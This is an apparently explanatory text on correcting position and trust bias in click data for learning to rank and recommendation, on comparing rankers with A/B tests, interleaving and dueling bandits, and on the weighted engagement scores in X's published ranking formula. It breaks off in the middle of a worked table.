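*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four explanations of position bias by changing the order of results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. In this experiment, the cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the list. Simpler explanations fitted poorly, including the usual form of the examination model, in which attention simply fades with position.

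The cascade model allows only one click per search and counts every click as a success. Olivier Chapelle and Ya Zhang dropped both assumptions in their 2009 dynamic Bayesian model. In their model, each page has one probability of being clicked by a user who sees it and another of satisfying her after the click. A satisfied user stops, while an unsatisfied one either continues to the next result or gives up. A page with a misleading title might attract clicks from 80% of the users who see it but satisfy only 10% of those who click, which is 8% of everyone who saw it. A page with a duller title might attract clicks from 40% and satisfy 70% of them, which is 28% of everyone who saw it.

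In their basic form, these models estimate relevance separately for each page and query, so they need many searches for the same words. They therefore can't handle rare queries or personal search, in which people look through their own email or files and no two users have the same documents.

### Weighting each click

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel found a way to use clicks on queries that never repeat. They weight each click by 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that a user looks at the result, rather than estimating the relevance of each page. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. If one user in five looks at the fifth result, a click there counts as five clicks, to make up for the four users in five who never looked.

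The weighted clicks can show how well a new ranker would have served past users. Joachims and his co-authors measure a ranker by adding up the positions in which it places the relevant pages, so a lower total is better. Take a page that is relevant to a user. The old ranker put it where she had a probability p of looking, and the new ranker puts it in position k. If she looked, she clicked, and the page adds k ÷ p to the total. If she did not look, it adds nothing. On average it adds

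p × (k ÷ p) + (1 − p) × 0 = k

The propensity p cancels out, so a relevant page adds exactly what it would have added if the user had judged every result. Irrelevant pages add nothing in either case, so the method works without knowing why a user did not click. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the propensities are correct and users had some chance of seeing every relevant page, since a page with p = 0 gets no clicks to weight.

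In the example above, A's 30 clicks still count as 30, while B's 10 clicks count as 50. The table gives the totals for keeping the two pages where they are and for swapping them:

| | A first, B fifth | B first, A fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 30 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 80 | 30 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 160 |
| Weighted clicks | 30 × 1 + 50 × 5 = 280 | 30 × 5 + 50 × 1 = 200 |

The raw clicks favour the existing order, and the weighted clicks favour the swap.

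Users sometimes click on useless pages and pass over useful ones. This makes the totals wrong, but Joachims and colleagues proved that the best ranker still has the best total on average, as long as users are more likely to click a relevant page they see than an irrelevant one. The positions in a list add up to the same number in any order, so a constant rate of mistaken clicks raises every ranker's total equally. The proof does not cover mistakes that are more common in some positions than in others.

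Joachims and his co-authors adapted Ranking SVM to train a ranker this way. Their version pairs each clicked page with every other candidate for that query and divides the penalty on each pair by the click's propensity. They tested the method on the Yahoo! challenge data, using assessors' grades to simulate clicks. Simulated users looked at the tenth result one time in ten, and about a third of all clicks went to irrelevant pages. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker came close to one trained on the full set of grades. The unweighted ranker hardly improved, because adding clicks with the same bias does not remove the bias.

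They also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, training on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. The engine then mixed results from different rankers into one list and compared the rankers by the clicks their results received, as Striver had.

| Weighted ranker compared with | Queries won | Queries lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
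| A ranker trained on unweighted clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The second comparison is the more informative one, since the two rankers differed only in the weighting.

### How to estimate propensities

The most direct way to measure propensities is to move results at random. For a week, the article search engine swapped its top result with one from a random position in the first 21. Suppose its top results get 30 clicks per 100 showings in first place and 6 per 100 when swapped into fifth. Their relevance has not changed, so users must look at the fifth position 20% as often as the first (6 ÷ 30). Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranker scores best. The lowest propensity on the article search engine was about 0.12.

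Swaps are less disruptive than showing results in completely random order, which Xuanhui Wang, Michael Bendersky and colleagues at Google did for some users in 2016 to estimate position bias in personal search. Their earlier method used the estimates to weight whole queries, whereas Joachims and his co-authors weighted each click.

The Google team's later method, regression expectation-maximisation, does not need randomised results. It starts with rough guesses at the relevance of each page and the visibility of each position, then uses them to interpret missing clicks. Suppose a page has an estimated relevance of 0.5. If it gets no click in a position that 90% of users look at, the chance that it was relevant to that user falls to 0.09. In a position that only 20% look at, the chance falls only to 0.44, because the user probably never saw the page. The method then updates both sets of guesses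 to fit these revised values, and repeats. It predicts relevance from the features of the page and query, so it can learn from similar pages when the same one does not recur.

A third approach, intervention harvesting, uses differences between past rankers. Companies often test several rankers at once, and these may put the same page in different positions for the same query. Comparing the page's click rates in those positions gives much the same information as a swap, without deliberately making anyone's results worse. The dual learning algorithm trains a ranker and a propensity model together, and uses each one's estimates to weight the clicks for the other.

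### When the weights go wrong

Weighting removes bias at the cost of more random error. With 100 showings each, the estimates for pages A and B have standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.15, so B's apparent lead of 0.2 could easily be chance. For a page that is relevant to everyone, the variance of one weighted observation is (1 − p) ÷ p:

| Propensity | Weight of a click | Variance |
|---|---|---|
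| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 49 |

At a propensity of 0.02, one accidental click counts as 50 clicks. The usual remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, no click counts as more than ten. Clipping brings back some bias, but it improved results on small sets of clicks. On those sets, Joachims and colleagues found that unclipped weights did worse than no weights.

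In one experiment, a ranker deliberately given wrong propensities performed much better when they were too high for rarely seen positions than when they were too low. Training on raw clicks is an extreme case of setting them too high, since it assumes that everyone looks at every result. A rough estimate of position bias is therefore usually better than none, as long as it overestimates the propensities rather than underestimating them.

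Propensities that are right on average can also be wrong for a particular query. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that only one person types. She looks at the second result 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the average user. The standard method gives her click a weight of 2.5 when it should be 2, and so overestimates the page's relevance by a quarter. Using each user's own propensity would remove this bias, but clicks from impatient users would then get very large weights. Niu and colleagues average the propensities of the people who type each query, which they prove is unbiased and has lower variance. The standard method's bias disappears if patient and impatient users search for the same things.

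The model of browsing may also be wrong. Most weighting methods take their propensities from the examination model, although the cascade model fit better in the 2008 experiment. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) reports a simulation of this mismatch. A ranker trained with position-based weights did much worse when the simulated users followed a version of the cascade model than when they followed the examination model, even with the same queries and number of clicks. Designers can take propensities from a cascade model instead, but they then have to know which model their users follow.

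### Correcting for trust

Weighting clicks by visibility doesn't correct for trust bias, the tendency to click a result because it is ranked highly, even when the propensities are accurate. In the eye-tracking experiments, students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. The weighting treats those extra clicks as evidence of relevance. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) emphasise this limitation in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*.

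Suppose everyone looks at the top result, and 90% of users click on it when it is relevant to them, but 20% also click when it is not. Even a useless page would then get 20 clicks per 100 showings. Dividing by the propensity cannot remove these clicks, so the correction has to subtract them first:

relevance = (page's click rate − click rate of an irrelevant page there) ÷ (click rate of a relevant page there − click rate of an irrelevant page there)

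For page A, this gives (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.14, less than half the earlier estimate of 0.3. In 2020, Ali Vardasbi, Harrie Oosterhuis and Maarten de Rijke proposed a correction of this form, called affine because it subtracts as well as divides. In a single search, a click on the top result now counts as 1.14 and a missing click counts as −0.29, so missing clicks are also used as evidence.

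The designer now needs two numbers for each position instead of one. The second is the rate at which people click on pages that are no use to them. This rate is hard to estimate from clicks alone because the logs do not record which pages were useful.

Gong and colleagues measure how much information about visibility and trust remains in what a ranker has learned, and penalise it during training. On the Yahoo! data, with simulated clicks that had both position and trust bias, their method had an NDCG@10 of 0.740, compared with 0.715 for the dual learning algorithm. With position bias alone, it led the best alternative by only 0.756 to 0.751.

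### The same correction for ratings

Missing ratings pose a similar problem, since people mostly rate things they like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares a recommender to a doctor who knows only how patients did on the drugs they took. Here the propensity is the probability that a particular user rates a particular item, and the method weights each rating by 1 divided by that probability.

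In the earlier song example, half of the listeners who would give the song five stars rated it, but only 5% of those who would give it two stars did. Weighting each five-star rating by 2 and each two-star rating by 20 makes the ten five-star ratings count as 20 and the four two-star ratings count as 80, which lowers the average from 4.1 to the true value of 2.6.

The bias can also make a bad recommender look better than a good one. Schnabel and colleagues built a full table of film ratings, so they knew the true errors, and revealed 5% of it in a realistic pattern, with high ratings much more likely to appear. They then compared two sets of predictions with the same number of mistakes. One gave five stars to films whose true rating was one star, and the other did so for films whose true rating was four.

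| Mistake | True average error | Estimate from revealed ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The usual estimate puts the two in the wrong order, because people had rated so few of the films they hated.

To train a matrix factorisation model, Schnabel and his co-authors divide each squared error by the rating's propensity. They tested this on Yahoo!'s song data, in which listeners had rated both songs they chose and songs picked at random, and on a new collection in which 290 online workers rated 24 coats they had looked at in a mock shop and 16 random ones. In both tests, they trained on ratings of the self-chosen items and predicted ratings of the random ones.

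| Average squared error | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The large gain for songs came partly from information that the unweighted model did not have. To estimate the propensities, the researchers used 5% of the random ratings to compare how common each star rating was among self-chosen and random songs. For coats, they used no random ratings and instead predicted which shoppers would rate which coats from facts such as a shopper's age and whether the shop promoted the coat. The error fell by only 9%. This method misses causes that are not in the data, such as a friend's recommendation.

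Schnabel and his co-authors also tested self-normalised weighting, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. This adds a small bias but often reduces the variance. *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes a later refinement, the doubly robust method, which also trains a second model to predict the errors on unrated items, then uses the weighted ratings to correct those predictions. Its estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) reviews other methods, which use a small number of ratings for random items to adjust the propensities. Such ratings are hard to collect because users have to spend time on things they did not choose.

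### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most of the evidence for correcting clicks comes from simulations, in which researchers use a formula for user behaviour to generate clicks from assessors' grades. The correction usually assumes the same formula, which gives it an advantage it would not have with real users. Lixin Zou and colleagues made a better test possible by releasing logs of 1.2 billion searches from the Chinese search engine Baidu, along with assessors' grades for about 7,000 queries. In their experiments, four well-known corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

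In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found problems with those experiments. A random order of the pages scored higher than any of the trained rankers. Zou's team had taken its propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks. About a fifth of the results in the logs were placeholders, such as a box showing other people's searches. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated new propensities, trained a better language model to represent the text, and compared six corrections with uncorrected training.

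The table shows the results with the new language model. Scores are discounted cumulative gain over the first ten positions, so they can exceed 1.

| Training loss | Raw clicks | Best correction tried |
|---|---|---|
| Each page separately | 7.55 | 7.66 |
| All pages for a query together | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Changing the loss raised the score by up to 0.69, while correcting the clicks raised it by at most 0.11. Plain inverse propensity weighting with the first loss lowered the score to 7.44. The corrections had larger but inconsistent effects when the team used them while training the language model itself. One correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but others lowered it by as much as one point. The best of the six language models used no correction.

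The corrections captured something about users, because they consistently predicted clicks better than uncorrected training did. But this did not lead to better rankings by the assessors' standards. BM25, a 1990s formula that scores how well a page's words match the query, reached 9.54 and beat every ranker trained on clicks, even those that had the BM25 score among their inputs.

Hager and colleagues considered several explanations:

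- **Little position bias.** This is easy to reject, since four ways of estimating the bias agreed that it was strong.
- **Too little variation in position.** If each page always appears in the same place, the logs cannot separate relevance from visibility. The same agreement between estimates makes this unlikely too.
- **More complicated behaviour.** The examination model may be too simple for Baidu's users, but in simulations it has still helped when users behaved in more complicated ways.
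- **Different pages and queries.** The clicks covered only the top ten results, while the assessors also graded pages from much further down. Only 13% of the assessors' queries appeared in the clicks used for training.
- **A good existing ranker.** The rankers that scored best also tended to agree with Baidu's own order, which left them less to gain from a correction.
- **Disagreement between users and assessors.** People in the middle of a task may want different pages from those an assessor would choose.

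BM25's success suggests the last explanation or the difference in pages, because position bias alone is unlikely to make a ranker worse than one of its own inputs. If assessors and users want different things, we cannot tell from the grades whether a correction would have helped Baidu's users. The test therefore does not contradict the live result on the article search engine, where users themselves favoured the weighted ranker. But it shows that gains in simulations are weak evidence that a correction will help on a large commercial search engine.

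### When the past ranker was already good

Airbnb, YouTube and other companies use two-tower models, which consist of one neural network that scores an item's relevance from its features and another that scores the effect of its position. During training, the model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. Afterwards, the company keeps only the relevance network. Several studies found that these models rank worse when trained on clicks from a better ranker, which is a problem for any company that keeps improving its rankings. Baidu's existing ranker illustrates this problem, and much recent work addresses it.

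*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) separates two causes, one of which is the lack of variation already mentioned. If a good ranker always puts page A first and page B fifth, raising B's relevance score and lowering the score for fifth place by the same amount predicts the same clicks, so no amount of such data can show which scores are right. To fix this, some pages must appear in more than one position. The positions only need to form a chain, with one page shown in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on. Similar pages in different positions can also provide the link if the model gives similar pages similar scores. The requirement becomes harder to meet as designers account for more sources of bias. For example, five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations to connect.

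Standard click models don't show when the data leave relevance uncertain. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) trains a model that returns a range of plausible values for each relevance and each position effect. A click rate of 0.1 could mean a relevance of 0.5 and a position effect of 0.2, or the reverse, and a designer who saw a wide range would know not to rely on either explanation. The ranges are only approximate, because in theory the training method rewards shrinking them to a single point.

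The other cause is a model that cannot describe users' behaviour correctly. Hager and colleagues proved that if the model can fit the true click probabilities and the positions are connected, the quality of the past ranker makes no difference. Bias arises when the model's errors are correlated with where the ranker placed items. For example, a shop's old ranker may have favoured products with fast delivery, while the new model has no data on delivery times. Products near the top will then get more clicks than their known features can explain, and the model will attribute the difference to position.

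In simulations, Hager and his co-authors withheld 36 of 136 features from the new model, and its estimates of position bias became more distorted as the past ranker's results became less random. They reduced the distortion by dividing each observation's weight by how often the past ranker had shown that page in that position. This propensity measures the ranker's behavior rather than whether the user looked. The correction fails if the ranker always returns the same order, and it cannot fix errors caused by the missing features themselves.

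Their analysis also suggests that earlier simulations exaggerated the problem. To imitate a strong ranker, researchers had sorted pages by the assessors' grades, which no model can predict perfectly from the available features. The simulated ranker therefore always had information that the new model lacked. When Hager and his co-authors replaced it with a ranker trained on the features, the harm from strong rankers shrank considerably.

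Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, use a method from econometrics that doesn't need propensities. They first train a model to predict where the old ranker would place each item from its features. If the model predicts fourth place and the item appeared second, the unexplained difference is −2. They then multiply these differences by the item's features and add the results as inputs to the click model, so that it can separate the effect of position from that of relevance. The method works with any type of ranker, and Islam and colleagues report better results than existing corrections on public and industrial data, with both weak and strong past rankers. It requires the old ranker to have been less predictable for some kinds of item, such as new products or results for rare queries, than for others.

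Showing some results in random order would help with both causes, because pages would appear in several positions and their placement would depend less on the information the old ranker used. However, the users who get those results would see a worse ranking.

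## Comparing rankings on live users

Logs record how people reacted to past rankings, so every correction in the last section estimates what they would have done with a different one. An experiment gives direct evidence because the site shows some users a new ranking and records what they do.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a site randomly assigns each visitor to get results from either the existing ranker or the new one, then compares the two groups on a measure such as the share of visitors who buy something. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the rankers. Netflix tests nearly all proposed changes to its product this way.

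A/B tests need very large groups. A common rule of thumb gives the number of visitors for each group as

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share who buy and d is the smallest difference the site wants to detect. At that size, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new ranker would raise sales by 1%, to 5.05% of visitors. The shop needs about 3 million visitors in each group, and four times as many to detect an effect half that size.

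Such small effects are normal. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes an online shop test planned for a 1% change in purchases, which gave each ranker 5% of the search traffic and ran for two weeks. *Learning to Comparison-Shop* (2025) reports a three-week test at Airbnb in which a new ranker raised bookings by 0.6%, one of the largest gains from a core ranking model there in recent years. In our imaginary shop, detecting a 0.6% gain would take more than 8 million visitors per group.

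Airbnb also has less traffic than a search engine. Its users typically travel twice a year and may search for days before they book, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*. Tests there take weeks, so engineers can try only a few of their ideas.

### Team-draft interleaving

Much of the noise in an A/B test comes from differences between people. One group may happen to contain more visitors who were about to buy anyway. Interleaving removes most of this noise by showing each person results from both rankers in one list, as Joachims's Striver did in 2001.

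The most widely used version, team-draft interleaving, copies the way two captains pick teams for a friendly match. Suppose ranker 1 returns pages A, B, C and ranker 2 returns B, C, A.

1. The system flips a coin to decide which ranker goes first in this round. Say it is ranker 2. Its top page, B, goes into first place, and the system records that B came from ranker 2.
2. The system then adds the highest page in ranker 1's list that is not yet in the combined list, which is A.
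3. It flips the coin again. Only C is left, so C goes to whichever ranker wins the toss, say ranker 1.

The user sees the pages in the order B, A, C, without being told which ranker supplied each one. She clicks on B, so ranker 2 wins this query. If she had clicked on one page from each ranker, the query would have been a tie. After many queries, the experimenter leaves out the ties and checks whether one ranker has won significantly more than half of the rest. If the true share is 55%, about 800 queries with a winner are usually enough.

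Two coin flips give four equally likely results:

| First in round 1 | First in round 2 | List shown | Ranker credited for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker 1 | Ranker 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranker 2 | Ranker 1 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranker 2 | Ranker 2 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Random clicks favour neither ranker on average. Under the older method, balanced interleaving, they could favour one, because a single click counts for whichever ranker placed the page higher. Ranker 2 placed both B and C higher than ranker 1 did, so random clicks would have favoured it two times out of three.

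But team-draft interleaving can miss a difference between rankers, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose everyone who types this query wants page C. Ranker 2 serves them better because it puts C second instead of third, yet a coin flip decides which ranker gets the credit, so the two tie on average. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that the method's expected result can therefore differ from the true difference in click rates.

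Zhang and colleagues think this matters little in practice. A related method at Airbnb matched A/B test results slightly better when it ignored differences of up to two places rather than only one. The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 over 30 experiments, which is too small a change to settle the question.

### The arXiv experiment

To test whether clicks can identify the better of two rankers, researchers need rankers whose relative quality they already know. In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) created such rankers by degrading the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers.

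They built two series of rankers, each starting from the original. In the first, they stopped treating parts of a paper, such as its title, specially, then also shuffled the top results. In the second, they swapped two of the top five results with results from further down, then swapped four. Each step should have made the ranking worse.

The researchers first gave each ranker its own group of users, as in an A/B test, and calculated eight measures. These included the number of clicks per query, the share of queries with no click, how often people reworded a query, and the time to the first click. None reliably put the rankers in the right order. It is hard to predict whether a worse ranking will raise or lower some of these measures, because a reader may open more papers in search of a good one or give up without opening any.

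The researchers then compared the rankers in pairs on the same site, using both balanced and team-draft interleaving, and both methods gave accurate results. The readers and the kind of data were the same as before, so the improvement came from letting each reader compare the rankers directly. The eight measures might have worked with far more traffic. The damage to the rankers was also cruder than the differences engineers usually want to detect.

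Chapelle, Joachims and two colleagues extended the evidence to two major commercial search engines in *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012). Interleaving generally agreed with assessors' judgements and with ordinary click measures, but needed only 1% to 10% as much data as the click measures. They also improved the test by learning how much weight to give each kind of click.

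### Results from industry

Companies report similar gains in sensitivity. A gain of 50 means that interleaving needs a fiftieth of the traffic to detect a difference as reliably as an A/B test. In 2024, the food delivery company DoorDash published a table that lists gains of about 100 for Netflix, 10 to 50 for the online marketplace Etsy, and 100 to 500 for DoorDash itself. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a gain of 60 over ten experiments. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each depends on the measure the company used in its A/B tests.

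Interleaving's speed is useful only if it picks the same winner as an A/B test. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 29 changes to Airbnb's ranker that went through both tests. They used a version of team-draft interleaving that pairs the two rankers' next listings and counts which one the user eventually books. When both rankers offer the same listing, neither gets credit. Interleaving was about 50 times as sensitive as an A/B test and agreed with it on the direction of the effect in 82% of cases. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the A/B tests, which are noisy too.

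In one test, Airbnb's engineers deliberately moved a random listing to the top of the results. Interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks.

One of the disagreements had a clear cause. A new ranker moved some listings up to serve a second goal, and its designers hoped this would not reduce bookings. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test, where each user saw only one ranker's list, but interleaving showed a significant loss. Users who saw the mixed list could compare the promoted listings directly with more attractive ones from the old ranker, and they chose the latter. Interleaving correctly measured which listings people preferred, but the company wanted to know how many they would book if the new ranker replaced the old one.

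Airbnb now also uses a method that runs both rankers for every search but shows the user one ranker's list instead of mixing the two. It then checks where the listing the user books would have appeared in the other list. This method was up to 100 times as sensitive as an A/B test. Like interleaving, it is used to choose candidates for A/B tests, and Airbnb still decides what to launch based on those tests.

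A smaller site can run the same kind of comparison over a longer period. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) tested five recommenders on GESIS Search, a German search engine for social scientists. Each recommender suggested items similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Comparing all ten pairs took about 23 weeks and 11,765 clicks. The three recommenders that matched items by meaning beat the one that matched words, taking 69% to 75% of the wins. They also beat a more elaborate one that predicted the next click from eight years of browsing records.

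### The dueling bandit problem

Testing every pair of rankers equally, as Türkmen and Hienert did, sends a lot of traffic to poor ones. A site could instead drop rankers that are clearly losing early on, but it might then discard a good one that had an unlucky start.

Statisticians study this trade-off as the bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide her coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. In the dueling bandit problem, which Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and their colleagues introduced in 2009, she picks two options at a time and learns only which one won that round, not the payout of either. Each interleaved query is a round of this kind, with two rankings as the options.

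The cost of learning is called regret. If b* is the best option, and the system compares options x and y, the regret for that round is

(chance that b* beats x − ½) + (chance that b* beats y − ½)

If the best ranker beats x in 60% of duels and y in 70%, comparing x with y adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. Comparing the best ranker with x adds only 0.1, and comparing it with itself adds nothing. To keep total regret low over all rounds, a good algorithm therefore has to stop experimenting eventually.

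Yue and his colleagues' first algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps one option as the champion and compares it with all the others. It drops an option once the evidence shows that the champion is better, and replaces the champion if another option proves better. The expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of duels, so it is roughly twice as large after a million duels as after a thousand.

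That guarantee assumes consistent preferences. One condition is that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Türkmen and Hienert report that their results satisfy this condition. Three of the ten possible trios in their data miss it by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, but chance could easily explain gaps of that size.

### Learning a ranker from duels

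Interleaved Filter chooses from a fixed list of rankers. A ranker with hundreds of adjustable weights has infinitely many versions, and no site could test them all. Yue and Joachims dealt with this case in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in which to change the weights.
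2. Create a candidate ranker by moving the current weights a distance δ in that direction.
3. Interleave the two rankers' results for the next query.
4. If the candidate wins, move the current weights a smaller distance γ in the same direction. Otherwise leave them alone.

Suppose the current weights are 2 for matching words in the title and 0.5 for appearing in Google's top ten. The random direction is (0.6, 0.8), δ is 1 and γ is 0.1. Adding δ times the direction to the current weights gives the candidate weights of 2.6 and 1.3. If the candidate wins, the current weights move by only γ times the direction, to 2.06 and 0.58. The step is small because a single click is weak evidence, but over many queries the steps that improve the ranking should outnumber the others.

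Yue and Joachims proved that, under certain assumptions, total regret grows no faster than the number of queries to the power of ¾. The bound on average regret per query therefore falls towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many queries. With hundreds of weights, most random directions are also of little use. Later versions test several candidates at once with multileaving, which *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2017) describes as the same team draft with more than two captains.

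*Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank* (Harrie Oosterhuis and Maarten de Rijke, 2018) introduced Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, which uses only one ranker and no random candidates. The ranker turns its scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the order of the results at random, so pages with high scores usually come first. When a user clicks, the method treats the clicked page as preferred to the unclicked pages above it and to the one just after the user's last click. It then adjusts the scores to make those preferences more probable, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

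Each pair also gets a weight to correct for position. Take a list with two pages, where the ranker puts A first 80% of the time. The weight of a pair is the probability of the order with the two pages swapped, divided by the combined probability of both orders. Suppose a user always clicks on the top result, whatever it is:

| Order shown | How often | Preference inferred | Weight | Average effect |
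|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | A over B | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B, A | 0.2 | B over A | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The two effects cancel out, so the ranker learns nothing from her clicks, as it should. No one has to estimate how likely users are to look at each position.

In simulations, the pairwise method learned faster than Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent and ended with better rankings. Its rule for interpreting clicks suited the simulated users, who read from top to bottom. Oosterhuis and de Rijke therefore tested it again in 2019 with users who clicked almost at random and in no particular order, and it still did substantially better. They also showed that the 2009 guarantee does not apply to common rankers. The proof requires a single best set of weights, but no such set exists for these rankers because doubling every weight leaves the order of the pages unchanged.

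### When no option beats all the others

The dueling bandit problem defines regret relative to a best option that would win a majority of duels against every rival. Voting theorists call this option a Condorcet winner, and it may not exist. Users' preferences can form a cycle like that of the three search engines in Cohen and colleagues' example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each winning two thirds of the duels. An algorithm that replaces its current choice whenever a rival proves better could cycle through the three forever.

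Differences between groups of users can cause such cycles even if each user's preferences are consistent. On GESIS Search, the recommender based on browsing records beat the word-matching one overall, but lost to it by 187 clicks to 267 among people looking at research data. Cycles also become more likely as the number of options grows. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi et al., 2015) found that larger sets of rankers drawn from a collection of web search data were less likely to contain a Condorcet winner.

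Researchers have proposed several substitutes:

- **The Copeland winner** beats the largest number of rivals. In the cycle above, all three rankers tie with one victory each.
- **The Borda winner** has the highest average share of wins against the other options. It can differ from the Condorcet winner even when there is one. If A beats both B and C with 51% of duels, and B beats C with 90%, then A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher average (69.5% against 51%).
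- **The von Neumann winner** is a lottery over the options that wins at least half of its duels, on average, against any single one. In the cycle, it picks each ranker a third of the time.

The Borda winner also depends on which rankers are compared, so adding a weak one that B beats easily could change the result. The lottery avoids this problem, but the same user may get a different ranking each time she searches.

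### What clicks and short tests miss

All of these methods find the ranker that wins on the behaviour they count, so a ranker that favours misleading headlines may win on clicks. Counting later behaviour helps. *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons* (Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, 2015) adjusted the credit for each click to match the satisfaction measures that a web search engine used in its A/B tests, such as whether the user stayed on the page. Over 38 experiments, this raised agreement with the A/B tests by up to 22% and kept most of interleaving's speed. But those measures still infer satisfaction from behaviour, and Airbnb's bookings do not record whether guests enjoyed their stay.

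Slow effects are harder to detect. People may click more on an unfamiliar kind of result for a week or two and then tire of it, or put up with a worse feed for months before they leave. An A/B test can in principle run long enough to show these effects, and some companies look for early signs of long-term satisfaction. Interleaving cannot show them, however long it runs, because everyone in the test sees results from both rankers, so a person's decision to leave cannot be attributed to only one of them.

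Experiments also give some people worse results. The arXiv readers searched with rankers that researchers had deliberately damaged, and some Airbnb users got a random listing at the top of the page. Interleaving reduces this harm because it needs fewer people and takes only part of each list from the worse ranker. Online learning methods spread the poor results over time, and the results are worst at the start, when the ranker has learned least. A site can spare its first users most of this by starting with a ranker trained on old logs, but some experimentation has to continue for the ranker to learn about new pages.

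## Combining predicted reactions into one score

Airbnb can compare rankers by the bookings they bring in, but a social media platform records dozens of kinds of reaction, which often conflict. One post may get many likes and hardly any replies, while another gets few likes but starts a long argument. To rank these posts, the platform has to decide how much each kind of reaction counts.

Large platforms usually do this with a weighted score. For every candidate post, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

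score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Reports and other unwelcome reactions have negative weights. The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights, since how much a reply ought to count cannot be determined from logs.

### The published weights

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Facebook had used a similar point system, but no major platform had published its formula before, according to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The weights were not in the main code. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, took them from a readme file for the "heavy ranker", the model that scored the candidates. X published code for a new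 ranker in January 2026 and its weights on 13 August.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 list gave a further 75 for a reply that the post's author then responded to. It also gave −74 for negative feedback, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The August 2026 weights include 20 for copying a link to the post, 0.004 for each second of viewing, −43.2 for marking the post "not interested" and −58.8 for muting its author.

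### A calm post and a provocative one

Suppose the ranker is choosing between two posts for one user. She has a 10% chance of liking the calm post, a 0.5% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. For the provocative post, the chances are 3%, 3% and 0.03%. The table multiplies each probability by its weight:

| | Calm, 2023 | Provocative, 2023 | Calm, August 2026 | Provocative, August 2026 |
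|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 0.068 | 0.405 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
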